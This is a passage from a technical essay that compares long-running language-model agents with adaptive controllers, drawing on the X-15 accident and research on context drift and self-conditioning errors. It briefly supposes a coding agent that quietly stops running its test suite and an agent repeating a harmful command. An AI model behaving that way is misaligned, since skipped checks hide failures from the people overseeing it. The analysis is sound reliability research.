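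Noise can also produce bursts, because the adaptation law feeds sensor noise into the controller's coefficients. Åström examines the simplest version, a variable $x$ that returns to zero at an average rate of 1 while noise of intensity $r_{11}$ disturbs that rate and a separate noise pushes $x$ directly. $x$ always comes back, but large excursions are far more common than in a normal distribution. At $r_{11} = 1$, an excursion twice as large as another is only about eight times rarer, however large the two are. Above $r_{11} = 2$ the variance is infinite, so the average squared error never settles to a fixed value, however long the run.

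*Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) proves that, for a wide class of estimators, a small disturbance can cause large bursts. A simple case, with numbers chosen here for illustration, shows the idea of the proof. Suppose that a plant multiplies its input by 1 and that a disturbance of at most 0.01 affects the output. While the input stays below 0.001, a disturbance equal to ten times the input makes the plant look exactly like one that multiplies by 11, so a good estimator converges to 11. If the input then jumps to 1, the estimated output is wrong by 10, a thousand times the largest disturbance. An even smaller disturbance can lead to the same final error if the initial input is also smaller. The size of that error depends only on the later input and on the range of parameter values that the designer allows.

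Tsakalis attributes this to the objective of fitting recent data, which all these estimators share, so a more sophisticated estimator of the same kind would not help. He adds a case with no disturbance, in which the plant changes during a quiet period without affecting the current signals. The data then contain no trace of the change, and a large error appears as soon as the input changes. Both results concern the worst case. The disturbance in the example has to follow the input precisely, which natural noise would rarely do for long. The proofs show that a controller's good performance under uniform conditions doesn't guarantee good performance under new ones, but they don't show how often it will fail.

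The same caution applies to an agent that has done forty similar tasks in a row. Suppose a coding agent works through a long series of documentation edits and gradually stops running the test suite. This does no harm until a task involves code. The first failure would then expose the habit, as a burst exposes a bad estimate, but correction is less certain than in the estimator, where the sign and size of the error push the parameter back. The agent's failed attempts enter its context as text, and the model might treat them as mistakes to avoid or as examples to continue.

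### A model that fits only the current controller

Engineers often adapt a controller in rounds. They run the plant, fit a model to the data, design a better controller from the model, install it and repeat. Anderson argues that a fitted model is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so a controller redesigned from it may cause instability.

He compares two plants,

$$\frac{1}{s+1} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{(s+1)(0.1s+1)}.$$

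The second has an additional lag of a tenth of a second. Without feedback, their outputs after a sudden step in the input never differ by more than 8% of the final value, a difference that would be easy to miss in noisy data. They are also hard to tell apart under weak feedback.

With a feedback gain of 100, the first plant has its pole at $-101$ and settles in a few hundredths of a second without overshooting. The second overshoots its target by 58% and then oscillates at about five cycles per second. It is stable, but only narrowly. Adding a third lag of only 0.02 seconds would make the loop unstable at this gain, even though it would change the open-loop response by less than 2% of the final value.

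An engineer who fits the simpler model to open-loop data alone sees no reason to avoid a gain of 100, because in that model a higher gain is always better. The extra lags have little effect in the conditions that produced the data, but they dominate under the new controller. More open-loop data would improve the estimates of the slow behavior, and the engineer might then raise the gain with more confidence.

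Conversely, a model that is good enough for a strong controller can be useless for a weak one. The plants $1/(s+1)$ and $1/(s-1)$ behave almost identically under feedback with a gain of 100, which puts their closed-loop poles at $-101$ and $-99$. Without feedback, the first is stable and the second diverges.

Annaswamy and Fradkov trace this tension back to Feldbaum, who argued in 1960 that a controller of an uncertain plant has to probe it to learn about it, but also has to act cautiously while uncertain. Doing too much of either interferes with the other. They also observe that being able to predict a system doesn't translate directly into being able to control it.

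People who deploy agents make comparable redesigns when they change the permissions or tools. Suppose an agent has worked for a week with a person approving every command. Its record reflects the work of both the agent and the reviewer. If the company then removes the approval step because the record is good, mistakes that the reviewer used to stop will reach the file system, and their results will enter the agent's context. The week of data contains little evidence about how the agent responds to those results.

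### The X-15 accident of 1967

The X-15 was a rocket-powered aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. Its fatal crash, on 15 November 1967, killed Major Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) describe the crash in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* as the only loss of crew on an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

Adams flew the third X-15, the only one with Honeywell's MH-96 adaptive controller. A typical mission went from dense air to near vacuum and back within minutes, and the MH-96 adjusted its gain as the tail surfaces lost and regained their effect. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it raised the gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly on the verge of instability, so the loop always ran with almost no margin. A filter isolated the frequency of this oscillation,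 and a "gain changer" lowered the gain if the amplitude exceeded a preset level and raised it otherwise.

The system worked well for most of its 65 flights. In *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, Thompson and Welsh count only two persistent failures, each in a single axis. They consider the adaptive aircraft superior to the other X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere, mainly because it damped oscillations earlier during re-entry.

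The gain changer depended on one small signal, which other signals could imitate or hide. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own stick movements all contain some of the frequency that the filter let through, so they made the gain changer lower the gain more than necessary. Large, slow signals were more dangerous. They drove the electronics to their limits, where the small oscillation no longer registered, and the gain rose past the critical value. The oscillation then grew until the actuators were moving as fast as they could, and became a limit cycle, a steady oscillation that sustains itself. Thompson and Welsh report that this had happened in flight.

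Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the last flight second by second:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15 separates from its B-52 carrier |
| 10:31:07 | At about 90,000 feet, a motor in a wingtip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the electrical system |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 10:31:40–10:32:00 | A planned wing-rocking maneuver exceeds its limits, and the nose begins to drift to the right |
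| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to manual control of the small steering rockets |
| 10:33:25 | Ground control calls the flight "a little bit high" but in "real good shape" |
| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

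The limit cycle began 36 seconds after Adams reported the spin, so it can't have caused the loss of control. The accident started with the arcing motor, an off-the-shelf part that had caused no trouble at lower altitudes. NASA (2015) faults the designers for assuming, without rigorous analysis, that the motor would be safe in all flight conditions. Barshi and colleagues add that management had not required environmental tests for experiments of this kind.

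The instruments and the decisions of the pilot and ground control made matters worse. Adams's main attitude display did not clearly show which of its two modes was active, and his inputs suggest that he read it as if it were in the other mode. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, conclude that the electrical and instrument failures substantially affected his decisions. Ground control knew about the warning lights and had noticed erratic telemetry, but continued the mission. Orr and colleagues think that the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted then.

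The MH-96 contributed in two ways. During the disturbance, electrical noise repeatedly pushed its gains below the critical level and delayed their return, as Thompson and Welsh show from the flight data. This weakened the damping while Adams already had unreliable instruments. The controller did much greater harm after the spin. The thin air at high altitude had driven the gains toward their maximum, where the MH-96 was known to enter limit cycles. As the aircraft dived into denser air, the control surfaces became effective again and the gain needed to fall quickly, but it did not. The surfaces swung from one end of their range to the other at 26° per second, which kept the aircraft from pulling out of the dive. Barshi and colleagues attribute the breakup to the structural loads from this oscillation. They think it would probably not have occurred if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when he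 switched to manual control, as the procedure required.

A later simulation suggests that the controller was more to blame. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, representing the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the two tail surfaces. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15° off its heading, left its flight path near the peak, spun and developed a limit cycle. With a modern adaptive controller that accounts for the actuators' limits, it recovered from the same fault. They conclude that with such a controller every X-15 flight would have ended safely.

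The simulation does not fully support that conclusion. Its 80% loss is an assumption and differs from the fault Thompson and Welsh describe, in which noise lowered the gains. The simulated aircraft never came out of its spin, whereas Adams recovered from his. The simulation also leaves out the confusing display and the decisions made on the ground. It does show that a controller designed around the actuators' limits can withstand a severe fault that the MH-96 cannot.

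Engineers knew about the limit cycle before the accident and regarded it as harmless on its own. Jeb Orr, who worked on NASA's review, explained it with describing functions, an approximate pencil-and-paper method for predicting when a nonlinear loop will oscillate. The method existed when the X-15 flew, and Orr warned that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed this case.

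## Whether a growing context acts like an adapting parameter

If an agent's context acts as an adapted parameter, the other parts of the control loop should also have counterparts in the agent. They do, although some correspond only roughly.

| Adaptive controller | Nearest counterpart in an agent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted parameter | The context, insofar as it changes how the model responds to new text | The same history can matter a great deal for one input and hardly at all for another |
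| Adaptation law | The harness appends text, and the trained weights determine its effect | Nobody wrote the rule down |
| Error | A failed test, an error message, a user's complaint | Often nothing measures the error |
| Reference | The instructions | They are part of the context |
| Plant | The files, programs and people that the agent acts on | The agent can change them permanently |
| Unmodeled dynamics | Slow or hidden effects that the agent does not anticipate | The agent has no explicit model whose gaps an engineer could bound |

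The adaptation law is the hardest part to match, because predicting where the next page of text will move the model requires a theory of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the context. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a way to measure how far a context has moved a model without knowing the law. It compares the model's answers and tool calls with an empty context to those with an accumulated one, and it counts shifts that come from ordinary reading as well as from persuasion.

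### A gradient step inside one layer

Language models are transformers, neural networks built around attention layers. In an attention layer, each earlier token supplies a key and a value, and the current token supplies a query. The layer compares the query with every key and adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query more closely.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a simplified layer of this type can carry out one step of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Their proof covers inputs with many dimensions, but the idea is visible in one. The context contains $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, and the task is to predict $y$ for a new input $x_q$. Start from a guess $w_0$ for the slope. One gradient step on the squared error, with step size $\eta$, changes the slope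 by

$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (y_i - w_0x_i)\,x_i.$$

Now let the layer use $x_i$ as the key, the error $y_i - w_0x_i$ as the value and $x_q$ as the query. Multiplied by $\eta/N$, its output is

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (y_i - w_0x_i)\,x_i\,x_q = \Delta w\,x_q,$$

which is exactly the correction that the gradient step would have made to the prediction. The layer's own weights have not changed.

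This update multiplies a signal by an error, as the scalar controller's adaptation law does, and it can likewise become unstable when the step size is too large for the signal. For the pairs $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, the true slope is 2 and the average of $x_i^2$ is 2.5, so each step multiplies the remaining slope error by $1-2.5\eta$. At $\eta = 0.4$, one step gives the right slope. At $\eta = 0.9$, the factor is $-1.25$, so each step overshoots further than the last. The limit on $\eta$ depends on the square of the signal, as in the MIT rule.

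von Oswald and colleagues also trained such layers on regression problems, and the resulting weights matched the construction. When they applied a trained layer repeatedly, the prediction error quickly diverged, because training had tuned the update for a single application. Scaling each update down to 75% made the error fall steadily over 50 applications.

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) proved that transformers can also carry out a form of least squares that adds one example at a time. In the paper's experiments, the predictions of a 16-layer transformer trained on noise-free problems with eight unknowns agreed closely with ordinary least squares and much less well with one pass of gradient descent.

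If in-context learning works like this, a growing context is less dangerous than an integrating adaptation law. In the construction, the number of gradient steps depends on the number of layers, so a thousand examples get as many steps as ten. Because the update is an average, each new example has less influence than the one before. If every example contains the same bias, the estimate settles at a wrong value, but the error stays bounded. The integrator in the Rohrs counterexample, by contrast, keeps adding to the parameter as long as the disturbance lasts.

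This protection is weaker when the learner produces its own data, as an agent does. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2026) proves that two simple statistical models collapse when they are repeatedly refitted to data they generated, unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the old data are kept. Ott suggests that a similar deterioration, "context collapse", can occur while a language model produces a long chain of reasoning. An append-only transcript resembles keeping the old data, while repeated compaction is closer to replacing them with new data. The proofs cover only the refitted models, so the extension to agents is a conjecture.

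### What carries over to trained language models

The 2022 results show that suitable weights exist and that training on regression problems can find them. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) objects that neither result is much evidence about a model trained to predict ordinary text. The construction needs key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, and those of LLaMA-7B, an open language model, are much denser. A language model's predictions also depend on the order of the examples, whereas gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order. In tests on LLaMA-7B, in-context learning and gradient training changed the model's outputs in different ways. The paper concludes that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent is still an open hypothesis.

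These objections apply specifically to the comparison with gradient descent. An adaptive controller's parameter also depends on the order in which signals arrive, so sensitivity to order doesn't rule out the broader comparison between a growing context and an adapting parameter.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a more general result that doesn't assume any particular learning algorithm. Let $a$ be the output of an attention layer without a certain piece of context, let $\delta$ be the change that the piece causes, and let $W$ be the weight matrix that processes the output next. Changing the weights by

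$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

has the same effect as restoring the missing piece, since $(W+\Delta W)a = W(a+\delta)$. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to every position in the text and to more realistic layers, again with tests on regression.

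In this sense, a context is equivalent to a change of parameters. But both $a$ and $\delta$ depend on the token the model is processing, so each token needs its own $\Delta W$, whereas a controller applies one $\theta$ to any input it receives. Dherin and colleagues approximated these per-token changes with a single fixed one, but they tested this only on a one-layer regression model.

The theorem also doesn't show that the change improves anything, since it holds for any prompt, even in an untrained network. The sequence of changes can be written as gradient descent, but so can any sequence of additive changes, as Dherin and colleagues point out. Their experiments are more informative about stability. In regression models with attention, the changes shrank toward zero as the context grew, as they would for a parameter that is settling. When they replaced attention with a recurrent layer,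 which compresses the past into a running state, the changes did not settle.

### How behavior changes as examples accumulate

Researchers have also measured the response of language models directly. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, filled the context with up to 128 questions and answers in which the answers fitted a certain persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same way. In three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the probability rose slowly at first, then steeply, and then leveled off. The curve fits

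$$p(N) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\kappa N^{1-\alpha})}},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, a negative $b$ represents the model's initial resistance, $\kappa$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, makes each further example count for less. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses the same form for models that infer the structure of a graph from context, and places the turning point at $N^* = (-b/\kappa)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$.

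With the illustrative values $b = -6$, $\kappa = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the turning point is at 36 examples. The probability is 5% after 9 examples, 50% after 36 and 95% after 81. One more example adds about two percentage points at the turning point, but only about 0.01 percentage points after 144 examples. The influence of new text therefore depends heavily on the text already in the context. An agent that has barely reacted to thirty similar events may react strongly to the next ten.

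The expression in the exponent keeps growing after the probability has leveled off. In this example, it rises from 6 after 144 examples to 14 after 400, while the probability only rises from 99.8% to nearly 100%. If the formula still holds at those lengths, the habit keeps getting harder to reverse after the visible behavior has stopped changing. This would be the closest counterpart to a parameter that drifts while performance looks fine. Bigelow and colleagues stopped at 128 examples, so the results for 144 and 400 are extrapolations.

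Free text is harder to describe with a formula, because one paragraph can carry far more evidence than another. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that models' beliefs still follow smooth paths through a low-dimensional space, at least in simple cases. Adaptation also has limits. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) found that open models often encoded a novel pattern from the context internally but struggled to use it. It also found that the best reasoning models available at the time could not use such patterns reliably.

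The most literal test of the comparison uses a transformer to control a physical system. Smith, Andrews and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to swing up a pole hinged to a cart and balance it upright, in *How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?* The masses and the length of the pole differed from run to run, and the transformer had to infer them from up to 50 time steps in which the pole swung freely. With all 50 steps, it succeeded in 86% of cases within the training range, compared with 78% for a fixed controller designed for the average system. The advantage was much larger on lighter, shorter poles outside that range, none of which the fixed controller could balance.

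More context usually helped, but on poles heavier and longer than any in training, success fell when the context grew to 50 steps. The transformer also balanced some poles after a single step, which isn't enough to determine three unknown quantities, so part of its skill was default behavior learned in training. Removing random disturbances from the training demonstrations had an even larger effect. Success with 50 steps of context dropped from 86% to 5%, because the transformer had no examples of recovering from small errors.

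This is good evidence that a context can act like an adapting parameter in a network trained for that purpose. It is weaker evidence about long runs. The transformer's window drops its oldest entry at every step, so after the transformer has been in control for 50 steps, the window contains only the results of its own actions. When the pole is well balanced, those results contain little information about its mass, and in adaptive control such uninformative data can lead to bursting.

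### When the goal is part of the context

A language model's outputs are probabilities, so they cannot grow without limit as the signals in a linear loop can. This rules out one form of divergence but provides little safety by itself. An agent can still alternate between two edits, much as the X-15's control surfaces swung from one limit to the other, or repeat a harmful command with probability close to 1.

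A more useful difference is that the context window is finite, so old text eventually leaves it or is reduced to a summary. An agent can also reason about its own history, so it may notice that it has tried the same fix four times and stop, which no adaptation law can do with $\theta$. On the other hand, a controller stops adapting when it receives no error signal, while a model without feedback still reads its earlier text and may continue the patterns in it, even if they don't help with the task.

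The greatest structural difference is that an autopilot receives the pilot's command from outside, where the adapting parameter cannot alter it, while an agent's instructions are text in the same context as everything else. Standard attention weights add up to 1, so adding other text can reduce the weight the instructions receive. Suppose the instructions contain 500 tokens and a layer gives each of them twenty times the weight of an average other token. With 10,000 other tokens in the context, the instructions receive half of the total weight. With 300,000, they receive about 3%. A trained model can counteract this by focusing more sharply on the instructions, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that it will.

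In 2024, Li and colleagues linked such a weakening of attention to the loss of instructions over a dialogue. Later tests on coding agents suggest that length is only part of the explanation. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real coding sessions and copied the context at various points. They asked each copy an unrelated question, which left the original session undisturbed. As a control, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of equal length.

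After one representative session, 17 of 23 models departed from their usual assistant style by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with filler text of the same length. For example, a model that would normally deny having preferences might name a favorite programming language. The change was often present at the earliest point measured. Since the filler was equally long, dilution by length can't explain the difference. Shuffled text from the session and text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the cause appears to be real working text in general rather than any particular event in the history.

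After long sessions, some models also failed to follow new instructions. When Ding and colleagues asked for a single shell command without any introduction or formatting, these models added both. The instruction came at the end of the context, so distance could not have weakened attention to it. But when agents continued the original task with their tools, the accumulated context made their tool calls more accurate, probably because it contained useful details. One short exchange that restated the assistant's role and demonstrated the desired format restored the usual style in nearly all the models tested, although control experiments suggest that other interruptions can have a similar effect.

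This shift in style differs from the drift of an adapted parameter because it appeared early and a single reminder could reverse it. In control terms, it looks more like a change of operating point than a slow accumulation of error.

### A toy model of errors that return

The following model is an illustration and does not come from any of these papers. Suppose that an agent makes an error with probability $p_0$ when its history contains none, and that earlier errors raise the probability in proportion to their share $s$ of the history:

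$$p_{\text{next}} = p_0 + g\,s.$$

The number $g$ is the loop gain. Self-conditioning, a model's tendency to err more once its context contains its own errors, corresponds to a positive $g$. An agent that learns from its mistakes has a negative one. The error rate comes to rest where $p_{\text{next}}$ equals $s$, which gives

$$s^* = \frac{p_0}{1-g},$$

provided that this is below 1. With $p_0 = 2\%$, a gain of 0.5 doubles the error rate to 4%, and a gain of 0.9 raises it to 20%.

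How long this takes depends on the agent's memory. If the agent keeps its whole history, each turn changes the share by less than the one before. The table gives the expected share when $p_0 = 2\%$ and the first turn is free of errors.

| Gain $g$ | Final level | After 100 turns | After 10,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 8.4% | 17.6% |

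The share covers 90% of the distance to its final level in about 130 turns at a gain of 0.5, but needs about 15 billion turns at 0.9. Anyone who observed an agent with a gain of 0.9 for 10,000 turns would see errors still increasing and might wrongly conclude that the drift has no limit. After 100 turns, the bounded case at 0.9 and the unbounded case at 1.0 differ by only 1.5 percentage points, so telling them apart would take many repeated runs.

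With a shorter memory, the agent reaches its long-run behavior sooner. If only the last 50 turns count, the agent with a gain of 0.9 gets close to its 20% failure rate in roughly 500 turns. At a gain of 1.0, the agent eventually fails at every turn, after about 1,200 turns on average. If the whole history stayed in memory, the error-free early turns would delay this far beyond any practical run. A finite window therefore doesn't make a loop stable, because it removes old successes as well as old errors.

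The assumption of a constant gain is probably wrong. If models respond to errors along an S-shaped curve like the one for personas, the gain is low when errors are rare, high in the middle and low again near saturation. Replace the straight line with

$$p_{\text{next}} = 0.02 + \frac{0.9}{1+e^{-12(s-0.5)}}.$$

This agent can settle at an error rate of 2.3% or 91%. If it starts well, it stays near the low level, and small disturbances die out. But a run of bad luck that pushes the share past about 52% moves it to the high level, where it stays. Measuring the average gain under normal conditions would not reveal the high level. The toy model treats all errors as equal and leaves out the agent's ability to recognize what went wrong. That ability could keep the gain low or make it negative.

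### What control theory has proved about agents

Eslami and Yu prove stability conditions for agents that adapt while they also switch between strategies. In their simplest theorem, the plant settles at a rate of at least $\gamma$ if nothing else changes. Adaptation reduces this margin by $L_\theta\rho$, where $\rho$ limits the speed of adaptation and $L_\theta$ measures the plant's sensitivity to it. Each switch can increase the distance from the target by a factor of up to $\nu$, so the agent must wait long enough between switches for the distance to shrink again. The loop is stable if the average time between switches satisfies

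$$\tau_a > \frac{\ln \nu}{\gamma - L_\theta\rho}.$$

Eslami and Yu tested this on a simulated linear plant with two strategies, each stable on its own. Without adaptation or delay, the formula requires at least 1.30 seconds between switches, and the simulation became unstable below about 1.2 seconds. If adaptation halved the margin, the required time would double to 2.6 seconds. Delays from reasoning and tool calls reduce the margin in the same way, and a larger theorem also counts changes of goal and workflow against it.

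The mathematics gives a plausible reason why an agent that learns fast and often changes its approach could fail even though each approach works. However, Eslami and Yu acknowledge that constants such as $L_\theta$ may be hard to establish for a language model. The larger theorem also covers only a memory that settles along with the plant, and an append-only transcript does not settle.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, start from conversations with real language models. They define drift $D_t$ as the difference between the word probabilities of a tested model and those of a stronger reference model that has the original goal in its prompt. They describe its course as

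$$D_{t+1} = D_t + f(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t,$$

where $f$ is the systematic tendency, $\eta_t$ is bounded noise and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a reminder. From this they derive a bound under which drift approaches an equilibrium, in line with the leveling off that they measured over short conversations.

Dongre and colleagues present the bound as an interpretation, not as proof that agents are stable. The derivation assumes that deviations from the equilibrium shrink by a constant factor at each turn, which means assuming a loop gain below 1, the very point in dispute. The formula also fails for strong reminders, because it gives a negative upper limit on the size of a deviation. Dongre and colleagues mention Bhargava and colleagues (2023), who analyzed how far a prompt can steer a model's output and found that short prompts can change it dramatically. That analysis covers what an operator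 could make a model do, not how the model's behavior changes without intervention.

Another approach is to put the adapting quantity outside the model, where the designer can choose how it changes. In *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, Subaharan (2026) gave a small language model a numerical mood, which a formula updated after every turn and the prompt then described. In a 25-turn conversation that became hostile and later friendly again, the mood recovered in all five runs when the formula had moderate inertia and in none when it had high inertia. Control theory can explain how the formula behaves, but the language model is still part of the feedback loop, and there is no known equation for how it responds to a mood described in the prompt.

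According to the survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), engineers who connect language models to machines usually avoid the problem by letting the model set goals or coordinate from above while a conventional controller handles the fast inner loop and enforces stability. The survey identifies the same open problem in every field it covers, which is to bound the language model's errors and build a stability proof on that bound.

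## Agents that repeat the errors and goals in their own history

Errors may become more frequent over a long run because earlier errors cause later ones, because the context has grown, or because the task gets harder toward the end. Counting errors cannot separate these causes, so researchers give a model a transcript in which some of its supposed earlier answers are wrong, keep everything else the same, and measure what it does next.

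### Planted errors in a running sum

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge, and in which almost any single step is easy. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct answers are 88 and 57.

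All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A constant error rate would also eventually produce mistakes in most long runs, since if each step succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ correct steps in a row is $p^n$. At 99% accuracy per step, about half of all runs contain an error after 69 steps. But Sinha and colleagues found that the accuracy of individual turns fell as the run went on. They counted a turn as correct if the new total followed from the model's previous total, even if that previous total was wrong, so one early mistake did not make every later turn count as an error.

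They then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. If the history has no errors, any loss of accuracy at turn 100 must come from the length of the context. If accuracy drops further when the share of errors rises and the length stays the same, the errors are the cause. Both effects appeared, and the one caused by errors is self-conditioning.

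Length alone had little effect on the larger models Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion weights. They were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but errors planted in the history still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning and in-context learning have the same cause, because a model trained to predict text continues the pattern in its context, and larger models are better at this.

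The loop gain in the earlier toy model corresponds to the slope of a plot of the error rate at turn 100 against the share of planted errors in the history. That slope averages at most 1 between an error-free and an all-wrong history, so testing only those two extremes could miss a steeper stretch in between, like the one in the toy model's S-shaped version.

### Thinking, self-checks and shorter histories

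Thinking models, which developers train to reason at length before they answer, were largely unaffected by errors in their history. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers and may weaken its tendency to continue a pattern. The software also removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the history, which may help the model consider each turn afresh. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. They could ignore those answers because all the original words were still in the context. An agent that has overwritten a file or compacted its history may not be able to start again from the original data.

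Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not have the same effect. The Gemma3 models still followed planted errors when the researchers supplied a written calculation for each earlier answer.

Instructions to check for errors also had little lasting benefit. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total at every turn and recalculate the whole sum if needed. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself.

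Hiding old turns worked better. Gemma3-12B stayed accurate for longer with a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the context, and shorter windows helped more. The method suits this task because the last total contains everything the model needs from its past answers. But a coding agent halfway through a large change would lose decisions it still needs.

The toy model does not by itself predict this improvement, because its expected long-run error rate is the same for every window length. The shorter context may have helped directly. Alternatively, models may respond to the number of errors they see, whereas the toy model assumes they respond to the proportion. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

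### A wrong number that stays wrong

A history can also preserve an error without producing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, up to 400 short records one at a time. The model had to number its answers, add two integers from each record and flag any code it had seen before. Without interference, it numbered its answers correctly in all 8,000 steps on each of two machines.

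Around step 100, Serval edited the model's latest answer in the history to make its number 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model's answers were still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. Sinha and colleagues' scoring would count these later answers as correct, because each number was one more than the last. The history kept the error as an integrator would, and nothing in the loop corrected it. The task had told the model to carry the number forward, so the error persisted partly because the model followed instructions. When Serval put a reminder of the correct number before every later message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

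Serval also tested text that a harness might add. A block of irrelevant text before every message broke the numbering in all 20 runs on both machines but did little or no harm to the additions. A task-relevant list of the codes seen so far broke the numbering just as reliably. Memory and retrieval systems insert text in the same place, so text that helps with one part of a task may damage another.

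In a further 200-step test, the irrelevant block caused numbering errors in 15 of 20 runs. No runs had errors when an exact reminder followed each block, but 19 did when neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder. A single reminder after the first error was unreliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, five never returned to the correct number, four returned to it but later relapsed, and four stayed correct to the end. The other two recovered only briefly or ended too soon to judge. Serval supplied the correct number from outside, so an agent would need an equally reliable source, such as a counter in ordinary code.

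### Failed attempts at a harder problem

Thinking models were immune to this effect on a running sum, but they may not be on harder reasoning tasks. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20%. New solutions tended to repeat the structure of the old errors, as measured by the number of edits needed to turn one structure into the other. The effect remained even when models received outside feedback or correctly recognized the error.

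A coding agent writes a fix, reads the failed test and tries again with the first fix still in its context. This is a more realistic case for agents than the running sum. Cheng and colleagues found that repeated rounds of self-improvement could make answers progressively worse in the most affected models. Training the models to fall back on a safer behavior and removing errors from the context restored only part of the lost performance.

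Usually solving a problem also gives a model only limited protection against earlier errors in the conversation. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares accuracy on individual problems with and without such errors. For GPT-4.1 on spatial reasoning, the correlation between the two was only 0.13 after two wrong answers, so its usual accuracy on a problem barely predicted its accuracy after those errors. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correlation was 0.52.

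A single word in a model's previous turn can shift its answer to a different question. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) measured this effect by placing a "Yes" or "No" in that turn. In base models and the smallest chat models, ten attention heads carried the entire effect. In models with 70 to 72 billion weights, the top ten heads carried only 28–40% of it, so the effect is harder to remove by disabling a few components.

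### Failure to recover from an early wrong turn

In conversation, users often supply the details of a request one at a time. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, imitated this by cutting complete instructions into pieces and revealing at most one per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. The user mentions only later how many snowballs he needs, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt, so a model that answers too early has to invent these facts.

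The 15 models scored 39% lower on average when the instruction was split across several messages than when they received it complete. Putting all the pieces into one message lowered scores by only about 5%, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The models' good runs became only about 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models often committed to an early answer and then relied too heavily on it. The two thinking models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did as badly as the rest. Their answers were about a third longer, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions.

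Earlier turns can lower a model's score even when the final message restates everything it needs. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 out of 100 when it received all the pieces in one message and 59.1 when they arrived over several turns. When the user restated all the pieces at the end, it scored 76.6. That last message contained all the information GPT-4o had needed to score 90.9, so most of the remaining 14-point gap must come from the earlier turns.

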